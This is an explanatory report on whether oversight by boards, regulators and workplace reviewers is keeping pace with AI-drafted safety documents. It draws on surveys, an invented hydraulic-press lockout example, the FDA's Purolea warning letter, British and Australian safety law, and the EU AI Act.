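# Oversight of AI-Generated Safety Analysis: Boards, Workplaces and the People Who Check

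## What AI writes in safety work and who is meant to check it

An AI-generated safety analysis is a risk assessment, hazard study, safety procedure or similar document that an AI system has drafted, wholly or in part. Employers have written such documents without AI for decades, because the law often requires them and because people who do dangerous work need instructions that fit the job. A supervisor can now describe a task to a language model in a few sentences and have a complete-looking document within a minute or so, but someone still has to decide whether it is right. This raises the questions of whether oversight by boards and workplace safety systems is keeping up with the spread of this use of AI, and whether the people who check the drafts have the skill, time and power to do so.

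### The documents

The risk assessment is the most general of these documents. It lists what could hurt people in a workplace, rates how likely and how serious each harm is, and sets out the controls. A job hazard analysis, also called a job safety analysis, does the same for each step of a single task. A lockout procedure describes how maintenance workers should cut a machine off from its energy sources and padlock it in that state before anyone reaches inside.

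Engineers use two more specialised methods. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a process plant section by section and asks what would cause deviations such as "no flow" or "high pressure", and what the consequences would be. In a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, each row of a table lists one component, one way it can fail and the consequences. Incident summaries condense reports of accidents and near misses so that managers can spot patterns and make changes.

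The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, has collected examples of AI used in safety work. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that draft risk assessments, policies and procedures, help with hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) and look for trends in old accident reports. One company told the researchers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. The published entry gives no method for that figure, and the space for "assurance", the processes that establish whether a system is safe to rely on, contains only "N/A". The company did report that managers analysed every document and that nobody used the model for high-risk operations.

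### The chain of oversight

Checking by managers is one part of a longer process, and each person involved should know something different. The worker who does the job knows how the machine behaves on a cold morning, which valve sticks and which step everybody skips. The reviewer assigned to check a draft should know whether it matches the job as the worker knows it. The safety manager needs to know which documents across the site came from AI, who reviewed each one, and what the reviewers keep finding. Executives decide how many reviewers there are and how much other work they have, so they need to know whether reviewers check the documents or merely sign them. Board members, who have legal duties of their own, should know where a wrong document could kill someone and what evidence there is that management's arrangements work.

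The safety manager's records and the board's dashboard show the same sign-off whether the reviewer spent two hours beside the machine or two minutes at a screen. They also don't show that AI wrote the draft unless someone records it. *Unsanctioned AI Use Rising Among Global EHS Teams* (2026), published in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, reported that environment, health and safety (EHS) professionals increasingly turn to unofficial tools while their organisations struggle with governance. A manager cannot assign a reviewer to an AI draft that nobody has declared. An organisation's governance gap is the difference between how it uses AI and what the people responsible for oversight know about, assign for review and check.

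The law makes a duty holder, usually the employer, responsible for controlling a risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) works from the principle that those who create risks are best placed to manage them, and it tells employers that a use of AI that affects workplace safety itself needs a risk assessment.

### What a check has to find

Verification means checking that a draft is correct, complete and true of the actual workplace before anyone relies on it. Proofreading covers only a small part of this. The reviewer needs competence, meaning the knowledge, experience and judgment to find what is wrong or missing. The reviewer also needs time, including time to walk to the machine and talk to the people who run it, and authority, the recognised power to reject a draft or stop the work without penalty. None of these can replace another, since an expert given one afternoon to check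 forty documents will miss things, and a reviewer who finds a fault but cannot hold up the job can only record it. Independent review also requires that the reviewer did not produce the draft and does not answer to its author for the result.

An error of commission is something false or unsuitable in a draft, such as the wrong voltage or a regulation that does not exist. An error of omission is a hazard, step or control missing from the draft. Either can hurt people. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) covered a survey in which 20% of workers had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI safety document.

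A false statement is easier to catch than a missing hazard because the reader can check it. Someone who reads "240 volts" can look at the nameplate. To notice a missing hazard, the reader has to work out independently what could go wrong, from knowledge of the machine and the task, and then compare that list with the draft. This repeats much of the analysis that the AI system was supposed to save. There is also no obvious point at which to stop looking, since the draft could have left out any number of hazards. A tidy template probably makes omissions harder to notice because every box has something in it. HAZOP teams use guide words partly to prompt questions about deviations that nobody had in mind, but the method covers only the parts of the plant included in the team's drawings.

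### An invented example: the hydraulic press

Suppose a factory has a hydraulic press with a leaking hose. A supervisor pastes the manufacturer's manual into an AI system and asks for a lockout procedure so that a fitter can replace the hose. The press, the factory and the draft are all invented. The draft runs:

1. Tell the operators that the press is going out of service.
2. Lower the ram and stop the press at the control panel.
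3. Switch off the main electrical disconnect (240 volts).
4. Fit a padlock and a tag to the disconnect.
5. Press the start button to confirm that the press cannot start.
6. Replace the hose.
7. Remove the padlock and tag, and restore power.

A careful reader with the company's equipment register open would see that the press runs on 480 volts, so the wrong voltage, an error of commission, takes a minute to find. The same reader might notice that the procedure omits a check for tools and people in the press before the power comes back. Any generic lockout checklist would reveal this omission, because the check belongs in every lockout procedure.

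The draft also leaves out the accumulator, a steel vessel in which compressed gas keeps a reserve of oil under pressure so that the press can move faster than its pump alone would allow. Switching off the electricity stops the pump but does not release the pressure in the vessel, which may stay at 200 bar, roughly ninety times the pressure in a car tyre. When the fitter presses the button in step 5, nothing happens, so the machine appears to be safe. When the fitter then loosens the hose, oil comes out in a jet that can pierce skin.

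An experienced safety professional at the same desk would probably ask about stored energy, a standard concern in lockout work. Suppose the supervisor puts the question to the AI system, which adds a line telling the fitter to check that the pressure gauge on the panel reads zero. That would look sufficient from the desk, but someone who maintains this press would know that the gauge sits on the pump side of a one-way valve. It drops to zero soon after the pump stops, while the accumulator on the other side stays full. The maintenance worker also knows that the accumulator is not in the manual because the factory added it years after buying the press. Careful reading could not have supplied the safe procedure, which is to open the accumulator's bleed valve, let the oil drain back to the tank, confirm zero on a gauge connected to the accumulator itself, and lock the bleed valve open.

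### How far the practice has spread

Nobody has a good count of how many such drafts reach a workplace. The published surveys measure something broader, and they disagree widely.

The highest figures are in Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's *The Safety Shift* (2026). Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, and the council is a US non-profit that campaigns against preventable injury. In February and March 2026 they surveyed 1,053 US safety leaders and managers online. Of these, 20% reported extensive integration of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and 2% no use. Even so, 51% named overreliance on AI at the expense of human judgment as a concern. *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*, an article in the council's magazine Safety+Health, gives that figure as 65%, but in the report 65% is the peak among organisations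 less ready for AI. Some 44% planned to use automation or AI to help offset the loss of retiring staff, who are among the people most likely to know about an accumulator that is missing from the manual, as in the press example.

VelocityEHS (2026), another software vendor, surveyed 1,008 safety professionals in March 2026 and reported that 70% trust AI-generated insights to inform safety decisions and 34% see a measurable return on AI spending. Its announcement does not give the share of respondents who use AI, so the 70% cannot be read as an adoption rate. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*, the company's chief executive, Matt Airhart, said that safety teams had mostly adopted their AI tools within the past year, many of them within three to six months. He also described heavy use of a job safety analysis tool that coaches workers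 who are not safety specialists through an assessment. If that pattern is general, the number of people who can produce a safety document is growing much faster than the number who can check one.

British figures from Astutis, a safety training company, are far lower. HSM's *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026) reports that one in ten of the professionals surveyed actively use AI, 29% are at the pilot stage and 32% are considering it. The article gives no sample size. It also reports that 84% of respondents lack the skills to use AI effectively or need more training, which may well be true, but Astutis has a commercial interest in that finding. HSM's later article, *Report highlights training strength, AI concerns* (2026), reports that business leaders were more likely to describe active pilots, while employees were more likely to report either full implementation or no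 consideration of AI.

The regulator's study is the most informative about what AI does, but it cannot supply an adoption rate. Chambers and colleagues started with 294 entries and removed 47 that were duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid, which left 247 use cases. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous survey that ran mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024, and HSE staff supplied the rest. Generating health and safety documents was the largest specific category, at 25.1% of use cases. This is not the share of employers who use AI that way, and a company with no AI had little reason to respond. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the participants selected themselves and that the sample is not statistically representative. The survey answers are also two years old.

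Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counted. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council asked about AI anywhere in a safety programme, including incident prediction, maintenance scheduling and data analysis as well as drafting. A respondent with one such feature in an existing software package could fairly answer "limited use". The Astutis category, "actively use", is stricter. The first survey also covered US managers in industries such as energy, chemicals and manufacturing, while the Astutis respondents were British professionals who answered a training company's survey. The Astutis results suggest that senior people may know about a pilot scheme but not what their staff type into a chatbot. It seems safe to conclude that AI is common in safety departments and that much of the uptake is recent. These results don't include the most useful number here, the share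 of safety documents that AI drafts.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Keeping pace could mean that oversight develops as fast as AI systems improve, or as fast as employers adopt them.

The best-known measure of improvement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and that the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon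 trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, moved the doubling time by less than 10% under every variation, although errors in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

It is unclear how much this carries over to a hazard study. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, in which a program either passes its tests or fails them, but no automatic test can establish that a risk assessment is complete. METR's results on judgment are weaker. In one task that Newsroom America describes, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even within AI companies, benchmarks may overstate the length of the tasks that models can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times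 as long as those OpenAI records on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A safety manager can reasonably infer from the METR figures that drafts will get longer, more detailed and more fluent within months, but has much less reason to expect that they will stop missing accumulators.

There is no comparable trend data on oversight. *Human by Design* (2026), from BSI, the British standards and certification body, reports that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme and that 75% had experienced an AI failure in the past year. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and a governance programme may not apply to lockout procedures. Comparing the 38% with the 98% of US safety leaders who reported at least some exploration of AI suggests a gap, but the difference doesn't measure its size because the two surveys asked different people about different things.

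Boards cannot reasonably be expected to match the pace of the models, since no company can rewrite its safety system every four months. A fairer standard is that, as the number of AI drafts in use rises, the share that a competent person with time and authority has verified against the workplace does not fall. Suppose a site issues ten job hazard analyses a month and its reviewer spends two hours on each, for a total of twenty hours. With AI, the site issues sixty. Checking them to the same standard would take 120 hours, so if the reviewer still has only twenty, each document gets twenty minutes. The reviewer will probably cut the walk to the machine first. A better model may leave fewer errors to find, but it does not shorten that walk. The company could keep pace by issuing no more documents than its reviewer can check, even without a current AI policy, a committee or a training course.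 Having all three would not by itself prevent it from falling behind.

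## The view that existing safety duties already cover AI

An employer has a legal duty to protect its workers even if it has no AI policy, and several public bodies take the view that this duty already covers safety documents written with AI. They include HSE in Great Britain; WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick; and Safe Work Australia, which develops national safety policy but does not enforce it. The European Union has passed a law specifically on AI, the AI Act, but these bodies rely on laws that hold employers responsible for dangers at work whatever tools they use. On this view, an employer who issues a lockout procedure that leaves out a pressurised vessel breaks the law whether a language model or a supervisor wrote it.

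### Goals and means

Some safety laws prescribe specific measures, such as the height of a guard rail or the interval between crane inspections. A goal-setting law states what the employer must achieve and leaves the method open. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the main British safety law, requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a mining case in 1949, the Court of Appeal took "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the example of the hydraulic press, a reviewer might need an hour to walk to the machine and talk to the person who maintains it. An hour is plainly not disproportionate to the risk of a jet of oil piercing someone's hand, so the employer must allow time for the visit.

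In its statement on AI, HSE concludes that goal-setting law is "applicable regardless of the technology being used" and argues that it gives innovators, investors and industry a stable legal framework. Stability is an advantage because a rule written around today's chatbots could be out of date before inspectors had learned to apply it.

The duty also stays with the employer. An employer who gives a fitter a wrong procedure creates a risk, even if a vendor's software drafted it. In a British prosecution under the Act, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and showing that AI wrote the document does not prove this.

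British law covers much of what a reviewer needs. *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require every employer to appoint one or more competent people to help it comply, and to make sure their number, time and resources are adequate for the size of the business and its risks. According to HSE's *A competent person*, this person has enough training and experience or knowledge to help properly, and the level of competence required depends on the complexity of the situation. The regulations also require a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and an assessment that misses the main hazard does not meet that standard.

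In the earlier example, a site goes from ten job hazard analyses a month to sixty while its reviewer keeps the same twenty hours. The employer is arguably already breaching the rule on adequate time, even without a law about AI, but no court seems to have tested that reading. The regulation on competent help also contains no express power to reject a draft or stop a job, so it covers competence and time better than authority.

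Some British safety law prescribes the means employers must use. According to HSE, the law sets specific requirements for some higher-risk work, and employers need HSE's consent before they start certain activities that cause particular public concern. Requiring consent lets the regulator examine the safety arrangements before anyone gets hurt, but a factory with one hydraulic press doesn't need it.

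### What the regulators tell employers who use AI

If using AI to draft risk assessments counts as a use of AI that affects workplace safety, HSE's requirement for a risk assessment applies, and the employer has to assess and control the risks of that drafting. It would have to ask which documents could lead to an injury if they were wrong, which facts about the site are unavailable to the AI system, and who would notice a missing hazard. It might sensibly let AI draft the office fire-safety checklist but not lockout procedures, or accept an AI-drafted lockout procedure only after a maintenance worker has walked through it at the machine.

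HSE has not spelled this out. Its statement gives no example of an AI-written safety document, and a reader could easily take "uses of AI which impact on workplace health and safety" to mean robots and monitoring cameras. The version online in December 2025 did not promise guidance. HSE now plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI, but it does not appear to be out yet. HSE also plans research that year, called ThinkSHARP, into how human performance changes when people hand mental work to machines. It wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel", which implies that it still is. This does not undermine the legal argument, but it suggests that many employers cannot yet work out from the general duty what they should do.

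Safe Work Australia has gone further, telling businesses to manage AI with the same four steps as any other hazard: identify it, assess the risk, control it, then monitor and review the controls. Thomsons' *AI at work* dates this guidance to 23 July 2026. Some of the detail would help with AI drafts. Businesses must review their controls before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks those controls may not handle. They must also consult workers before introducing technology that may affect safety, which in the press example could have brought in the one person who knew about the accumulator. Designers of AI tools have their own duties, including telling business customers about the hazards they have identified.

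Safe Work Australia's list of AI hazards does not include a wrong safety document. The nearest entry treats jobs in which "more tasks are focused on reviewing the output of AI" as a source of unstimulating work. That is a fair concern, but it is separate from whether reviewers catch the errors. Australian legislators are not relying on the general duty alone. HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations* describes a coming duty in New South Wales to ensure that work allocated by a digital system does not endanger workers, and reports that unions and industry disagree about whether AI needs additional safeguards.

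### WorkSafeNB's advisory

Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) describes a WorkSafeNB advisory listing problems the regulator had observed in AI-written safety documents. Some policies referred to the legislation of other Canadian provinces, and some documents cited US safety standards. Others were inaccurate or incomplete, raised privacy concerns, or left out hazards or required procedures specific to the workplace. The article gives no count of documents or employers, so it doesn't show how common these errors are.

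A reader who knows that New Brunswick has its own Occupational Health and Safety Act can spot the wrong province's law in minutes. The missing hazards are harder to find. WorkSafeNB tells employers to review and verify AI content before they use it and to check that legal references are accurate, current and specific to New Brunswick. It also points out that AI cannot replace an employer's knowledge of its own workplace. An employer can check the references line by line, but it has to work out for itself how to look for a hazard that the draft does not mention.

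The regulator states, "Using AI does not replace your duty to exercise due diligence." In Canadian regulatory law, due diligence is a defence for an employer that proves it took all reasonable care. An employer that issued a draft without reading it would have little evidence of such care. One that read the draft carefully at a desk but missed the accumulator might have a defence, depending on whether the court thought reasonable care required visiting the machine.

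WorkSafeNB took much the same position on safety manuals, procedure templates and training. Its *Beware of misleading sales tactics* warns employers about firms that sell these products and tells them that buyers are responsible for verifying that the products meet provincial requirements. This is good support for the view that AI needs no separate law. Employers have been buying generic safety documents for years, and they have the same duty to adapt AI-generated ones to the workplace.

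AI drafts differ from bought templates in one way that probably matters. A template has blanks, so the buyer can see that it is unfinished, but a language model will fill in the name of the site, the model of the press and the steps of the job. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* describes the more serious risk as content that is 80% right, confidently written and missing the 20% that matters most. The percentages are illustrative. One of the article's examples is a forklift refresher that describes safe driving but ignores where pedestrians walk on the employer's site.

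### The Purolea case

The clearest case of a regulator applying an old rule to AI-written documents comes from medicines. In October 2025, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The agency sent the owner a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026.

Purolea told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced its procedures, its drug product specifications, which set the limits a product must meet, and its master production or control records, which give the instructions for making and checking each batch. The company had not checked that these documents were accurate and complied with the manufacturing rules.

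FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a regulation from the 1970s that makes a drug company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the product's identity, strength, quality and purity. FDA needed no rule about AI because it treated the AI agents' documents like any others, and the violation was the failure to review them.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. Another regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, requires this before distribution. When the inspectors raised it, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA recorded this as overreliance on AI. Proofreading would not have revealed the AI's omission, because nobody at the company knew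 that the step existed.

Most of the letter is not about AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in the building, and a loading-bay door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It did not properly test its ingredients, including some at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Under a separate heading from the AI findings, FDA faulted the quality unit for failing to ensure that staff established or followed procedures, that they reviewed batch records before release, and that production controls were adequate. Two of the products, for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs. A company in this condition would very probably have received a warning letter even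 if it had never used AI.

Purolea had already stopped production and committed to stop distribution when FDA wrote. The agency gave it 15 working days to reply and asked how it would verify the drugs still on the market. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI agent produces. FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant for a full audit. The letter imposed no fine, but FDA warned that it could seek seizure of the products or an injunction if Purolea did not correct the violations.

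Eglovitch (2026) interviewed the lawyer Kalie Richardson for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Richardson thought FDA objected because nobody had reviewed the AI-drafted documents and they were completely inaccurate, not because the company had used AI to draft them. FDA's letter to Purolea supports the point about review. The claim that the documents were completely inaccurate goes beyond the letter, which identified no particular false statement in any of them. Richardson also thought that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. If so, an order to review the documents would not have fixed much until Purolea hired someone who could recognise the errors.

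The case shows that a rule written before the personal computer can apply to AI-written documents without amendment. It is weaker support for goal-setting law, because the regulation FDA used is fairly prescriptive and requires a particular unit to approve or reject particular kinds of document. The British Act contains nothing so specific about a lockout procedure for a hydraulic press.

### Whether the duty changes what employers do

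A duty can apply to every workplace in a country and still go unmet in many of them. HSE investigated a factory where tissue jammed in the rollers of a machine two or three times a day. The company's risk assessment, last reviewed in 2021, had correctly identified that the job needed formal safe operating procedures, but the company never put them in place, and a worker clearing a blockage suffered crushing injuries to his hand. The account does not mention AI. The law covered the machine throughout, but enforcement began after the injury.

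The regulators could reply that enforcement after an accident also influences employers who have not had one. Gordons LLP's *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) reports 250 prosecutions over twelve months, with a conviction rate of 88% and £34.5 million in fines. An AI draft might also strengthen a prosecution. Lawyers writing in British Safety Council's *The impact of AI on health and safety prosecutions and sentencing* argued that a company whose safety data pointed to a likely incident would find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen one. The same reasoning should apply to a company whose managers ignored a hazard identified in an AI draft.

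Inspectors visit few employers before an accident happens. Gordons LLP says HSE carried out almost 15,000 proactive inspections in the past year. BTO's *Health and Safety Executive's focus for 2026* reports that HSE achieved 94% of its 2025-26 target of 14,000, or about 13,200. The two law firms may be counting different periods. Britain has more than a million employers, so on either figure HSE visits fewer than 2% of them a year. Local authorities are responsible for inspecting many of the rest, including most shops, offices and warehouses. Hazards, a campaigning magazine sharply critical of HSE, says HSE inspections have fallen by over a third in a decade. It also says the average worker is now unlikely to see an HSE inspector even once in a working lifetime, which is plausible given these inspection figures.

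HSE would answer that an average is the wrong measure, because it concentrates its inspections on the most serious risks and the employers with the worst records. A chemical plant can expect far more attention than a joinery shop. HSE's board also heard in January 2026 that inspectors were alert to duty holders' use of AI and that the regulatory model enables them to assess competently how employers manage the risks. An inspector who doubts a lockout procedure can ask the fitter to demonstrate it at the press, which would reveal the problem without the inspector knowing anything about language models. This is a good answer for the sites that inspectors visit, but AI drafting probably spreads fastest in small firms, which they seldom visit, because those firms have the least expertise of their own and a chatbot costs almost nothing.

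No prosecution or inquest so far, in Britain or elsewhere, appears to have involved a safety document known to be written by AI. This is only weak evidence that the drafts are safe, because serious accidents often take years to reach court, much of the uptake of AI is recent, and AI's role might never become public. On 20 October 2026 magistrates in Leeds fined Leggett & Platt Components Europe £80,000 over the safety of workplace transport in a warehouse. An inspector quoted by HSE (2026) said that suitable planning and risk assessment could have prevented the incident. HSE's announcement does not mention AI, and there is no reason to suspect that the company used it. But a case about a bad AI draft could look the same, because the charge would be the failure to protect workers and the prosecutor would not need to prove who or what had written the assessment.

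The general duty works least well for a small employer who does not know what is missing. According to WorkSafeNB's *Safety Policy*, even a New Brunswick workplace with five employees must have a safety policy. In Britain, the employer can be the competent person. The owner of a five-person garage could ask a chatbot for a policy, review every line in good faith, and still not know that the compressed-air tank needs periodic examination. Purolea similarly did not know that it needed process validation.

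Regulators have partial answers to this. Ignorance of the law is no excuse, and an owner who lacks the competence has to get help from someone who has it. WorkSafeNB's *Health and safety consultation services* offers employers in every industry advice on hazard identification, policies and procedures at no additional cost. These answers work for an owner who suspects that something is wrong, but a document that looks complete removes some of the reason for suspicion. An owner who would once have called the regulator because they had nothing written may no longer call.

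A better reply is that a new law on AI would have the same weakness. Purolea did not know about a decades-old requirement central to its own industry, so it would probably not have kept up with a new one about AI, and the same few inspectors would have to enforce both. This reply is strongest against rules that merely repeat the general duty with "AI" added, and weaker against a rule that specifies who must check a document before anyone uses it. FDA could identify the unit that should have approved or rejected Purolea's procedures. Under the British Act, the employer at the press factory chooses who checks the lockout draft, and if nobody is assigned the job, the gap may go unnoticed until the fitter loosens the hose.

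## The view that AI needs its own rules and named owners

Some legislators, trade unionists and safety specialists think the general duty leaves employers too much freedom over who checks a safety document, now that AI can write it. They want rules specific to AI, a named person responsible for each AI draft, or both. A law can do either without the other. For example, a new law in New South Wales regulates AI at work without naming an overseer, and a law could require a named approver for every lockout procedure without mentioning AI.

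### How a document ends up without an owner

Suppose the supervisor sends the AI-drafted procedure to the safety manager, who checks the format and the legal references and assumes the supervisor knows the press. The supervisor assumes the safety manager would have caught anything dangerous. The fitter sees both names on the document and assumes at least one of the two has stood at the machine. All these assumptions are reasonable, but nobody has looked for the accumulator. The general duty falls on the company, so it gives none of them a particular reason to think the check is theirs.

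Before AI, somebody usually had to think through a job to write the procedure for it. A supervisor who pastes a manual into a chatbot can skip that step. This is probably the best reason to treat AI drafts differently from other documents, although employers who copied a template they had bought also skipped that step.

A rule that requires a named reviewer can take effect before an accident, because an inspector can ask who the reviewer is, what training they have and which drafts they have rejected. The rule also gives the reviewer some protection from pressure. When the production manager wants the press running by noon, a reviewer can withhold a procedure more easily with a legal power than with only a personal opinion. Safety law already has similar requirements for other hazards. Under Britain's Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, an employer with a controlled radiation area must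 appoint a radiation protection supervisor, even though the employer already has a general duty to protect its workers from radiation.

Rules specific to AI can also bind the companies that build it. An employer cannot see how a developer trained a model or where the model tends to fail. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources for the British engineering safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes the opacity of AI supply chains as a structural barrier to safety. It concludes that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace governance and assurance. The review covers AI in engineered systems such as power grids, not safety documents, but opacity is a problem for those documents too, because even a factory with an excellent reviewer cannot make a developer disclose a model's weaknesses.

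### Who holds the view

Ben Snyman, who runs the safety software companies AuditSoft and ContractorXchange, states this view most plainly. In The Safety Mag's *The AI Already at Work in Canadian Workplaces*, Snyman argues that accountability must rest with "a named human, decided before something goes wrong". Snyman also wants a record of what the AI system reviewed, what it suggested and who decided. A software company has an interest in selling tools that keep such records. Snyman addresses employers rather than asking for a new law.

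Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, led the review of English building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes* reports her lecture of 23 September 2026, in which she said of AI, "We cannot just let it run rampant". She thought developers had not considered the risks alongside the technology, so others had to "accelerate the debate". In these remarks she called for control over AI in general but did not propose a named reviewer.

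Her account of Grenfell is closer to the problem of AI drafts. She found people who saw their tasks in isolation from the purpose of providing safe buildings, much like the supervisor and the safety manager at the press factory. But she also found "a highly prescriptive set of rules, but with little or no enforcement", which suggests that a more detailed rule may not be enough. After her review, the Building Safety Act 2022 gave each occupied high-rise residential building in England a "principal accountable person". That "person" is often a company, so the named owner may not be an individual who has seen the building.

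Unions have concentrated on AI that manages people. The Trades Union Congress, the main federation of British unions, published a draft AI bill in 2024 aimed at decisions about workers, such as hiring and dismissal. In Australia, OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026* (2026), on a union-run site for workers' safety representatives, described the New South Wales law as "a shift in how technology is regulated". Neither text is about checking AI-written risk assessments, but the unions' main demand, that a person with real power should stand between an algorithm and a worker, would also apply to an AI-written lockout procedure.

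### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, from deployers, which use them at work. Article 4 applies to both and covers AI systems of every kind, including a chatbot in a safety office. From February 2025 it obliged them to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", which does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The legislators explained that the stricter duty had burdened smaller companies in particular.

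An employer could probably comply by offering a short course on how language models make mistakes. A reviewer who took the course would have good reason to distrust the lockout draft, but would still not know about the accumulator.

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and disregard or override its output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment.

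The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the employer. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

This nearly covers the competence, time and authority that a reviewer needs. "Support" could include time, but the article does not mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It also gives no specific protection to an overseer who annoys a manager by stopping something.

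No employer has to comply with Article 26 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In July the European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

### The Platform Work Directive

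The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. Their software may decide which worker gets a job, how much it pays and whether to suspend an account. Article 10 requires the platforms to have enough staff to oversee these decisions and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the power to override an automated decision.

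The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing their job, which goes further than Article 26 of the AI Act. Neither law guarantees time for oversight, though the requirement for enough staff comes closest. The protection covers an overseer who overrides the software, but it does not obviously cover one who approves a bad decision in good faith. A safety reviewer with similar protection could reject the lockout draft without fear, but might still be blamed for missing the accumulator.

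Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is hardly any experience of how the protection works. The directive does not apply to a factory with a hydraulic press. It is mainly useful here as a model, because it shows that legislators can cover skill, staffing, power and protection in a few sentences.

### The New South Wales law

Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* (2026) describes New South Wales as the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of AI at work. Its Digital Work Systems Act amends the state's main workplace safety law. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a "digital work system" means an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably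 practicable, that its use of such systems does not put workers at risk.

This wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot that drafts a hazard study, but it does not require anyone to review the draft. It is close to the existing general duty with AI added. A separate duty covers software that allocates work. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists the risks involved as excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discriminatory decisions, which are different from the risk that a hazard study omits a hazard.

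The Act's most distinctive provision will let outside union officials who hold a safety entry permit require "reasonable assistance" to inspect a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach, after giving between 48 hours and 14 days' notice. At the press factory, an official might ask to see the chatbot and what the supervisor had typed into it. The inspection could reveal that nobody had told the chatbot about the accumulator, but only if somebody already suspected a breach.

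The Act received assent on 18 February 2026. As of April, only the provisions about writing guidelines for the inspection power were in force. The main duties start by proclamation after SafeWork NSW has published those guidelines.

### Whether the EU Act reaches a chatbot that drafts a hazard study

Article 26 would help most with AI-generated safety analysis if a chatbot used for it counted as high-risk. An AI system can count as high-risk because of its connection with a regulated product or because Annex III of the Act lists its intended use.

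The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. A chatbot that writes a lockout procedure is not part of the press. There is a serious argument for reading the rule more widely. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can be a safety component simply because its failure would endanger people, even if its maker never intended it for safety. A wrong lockout procedure plainly endangers people, but the definition still requires a component of a product or of an AI system, and a procedure printed in an office seems to be neither.

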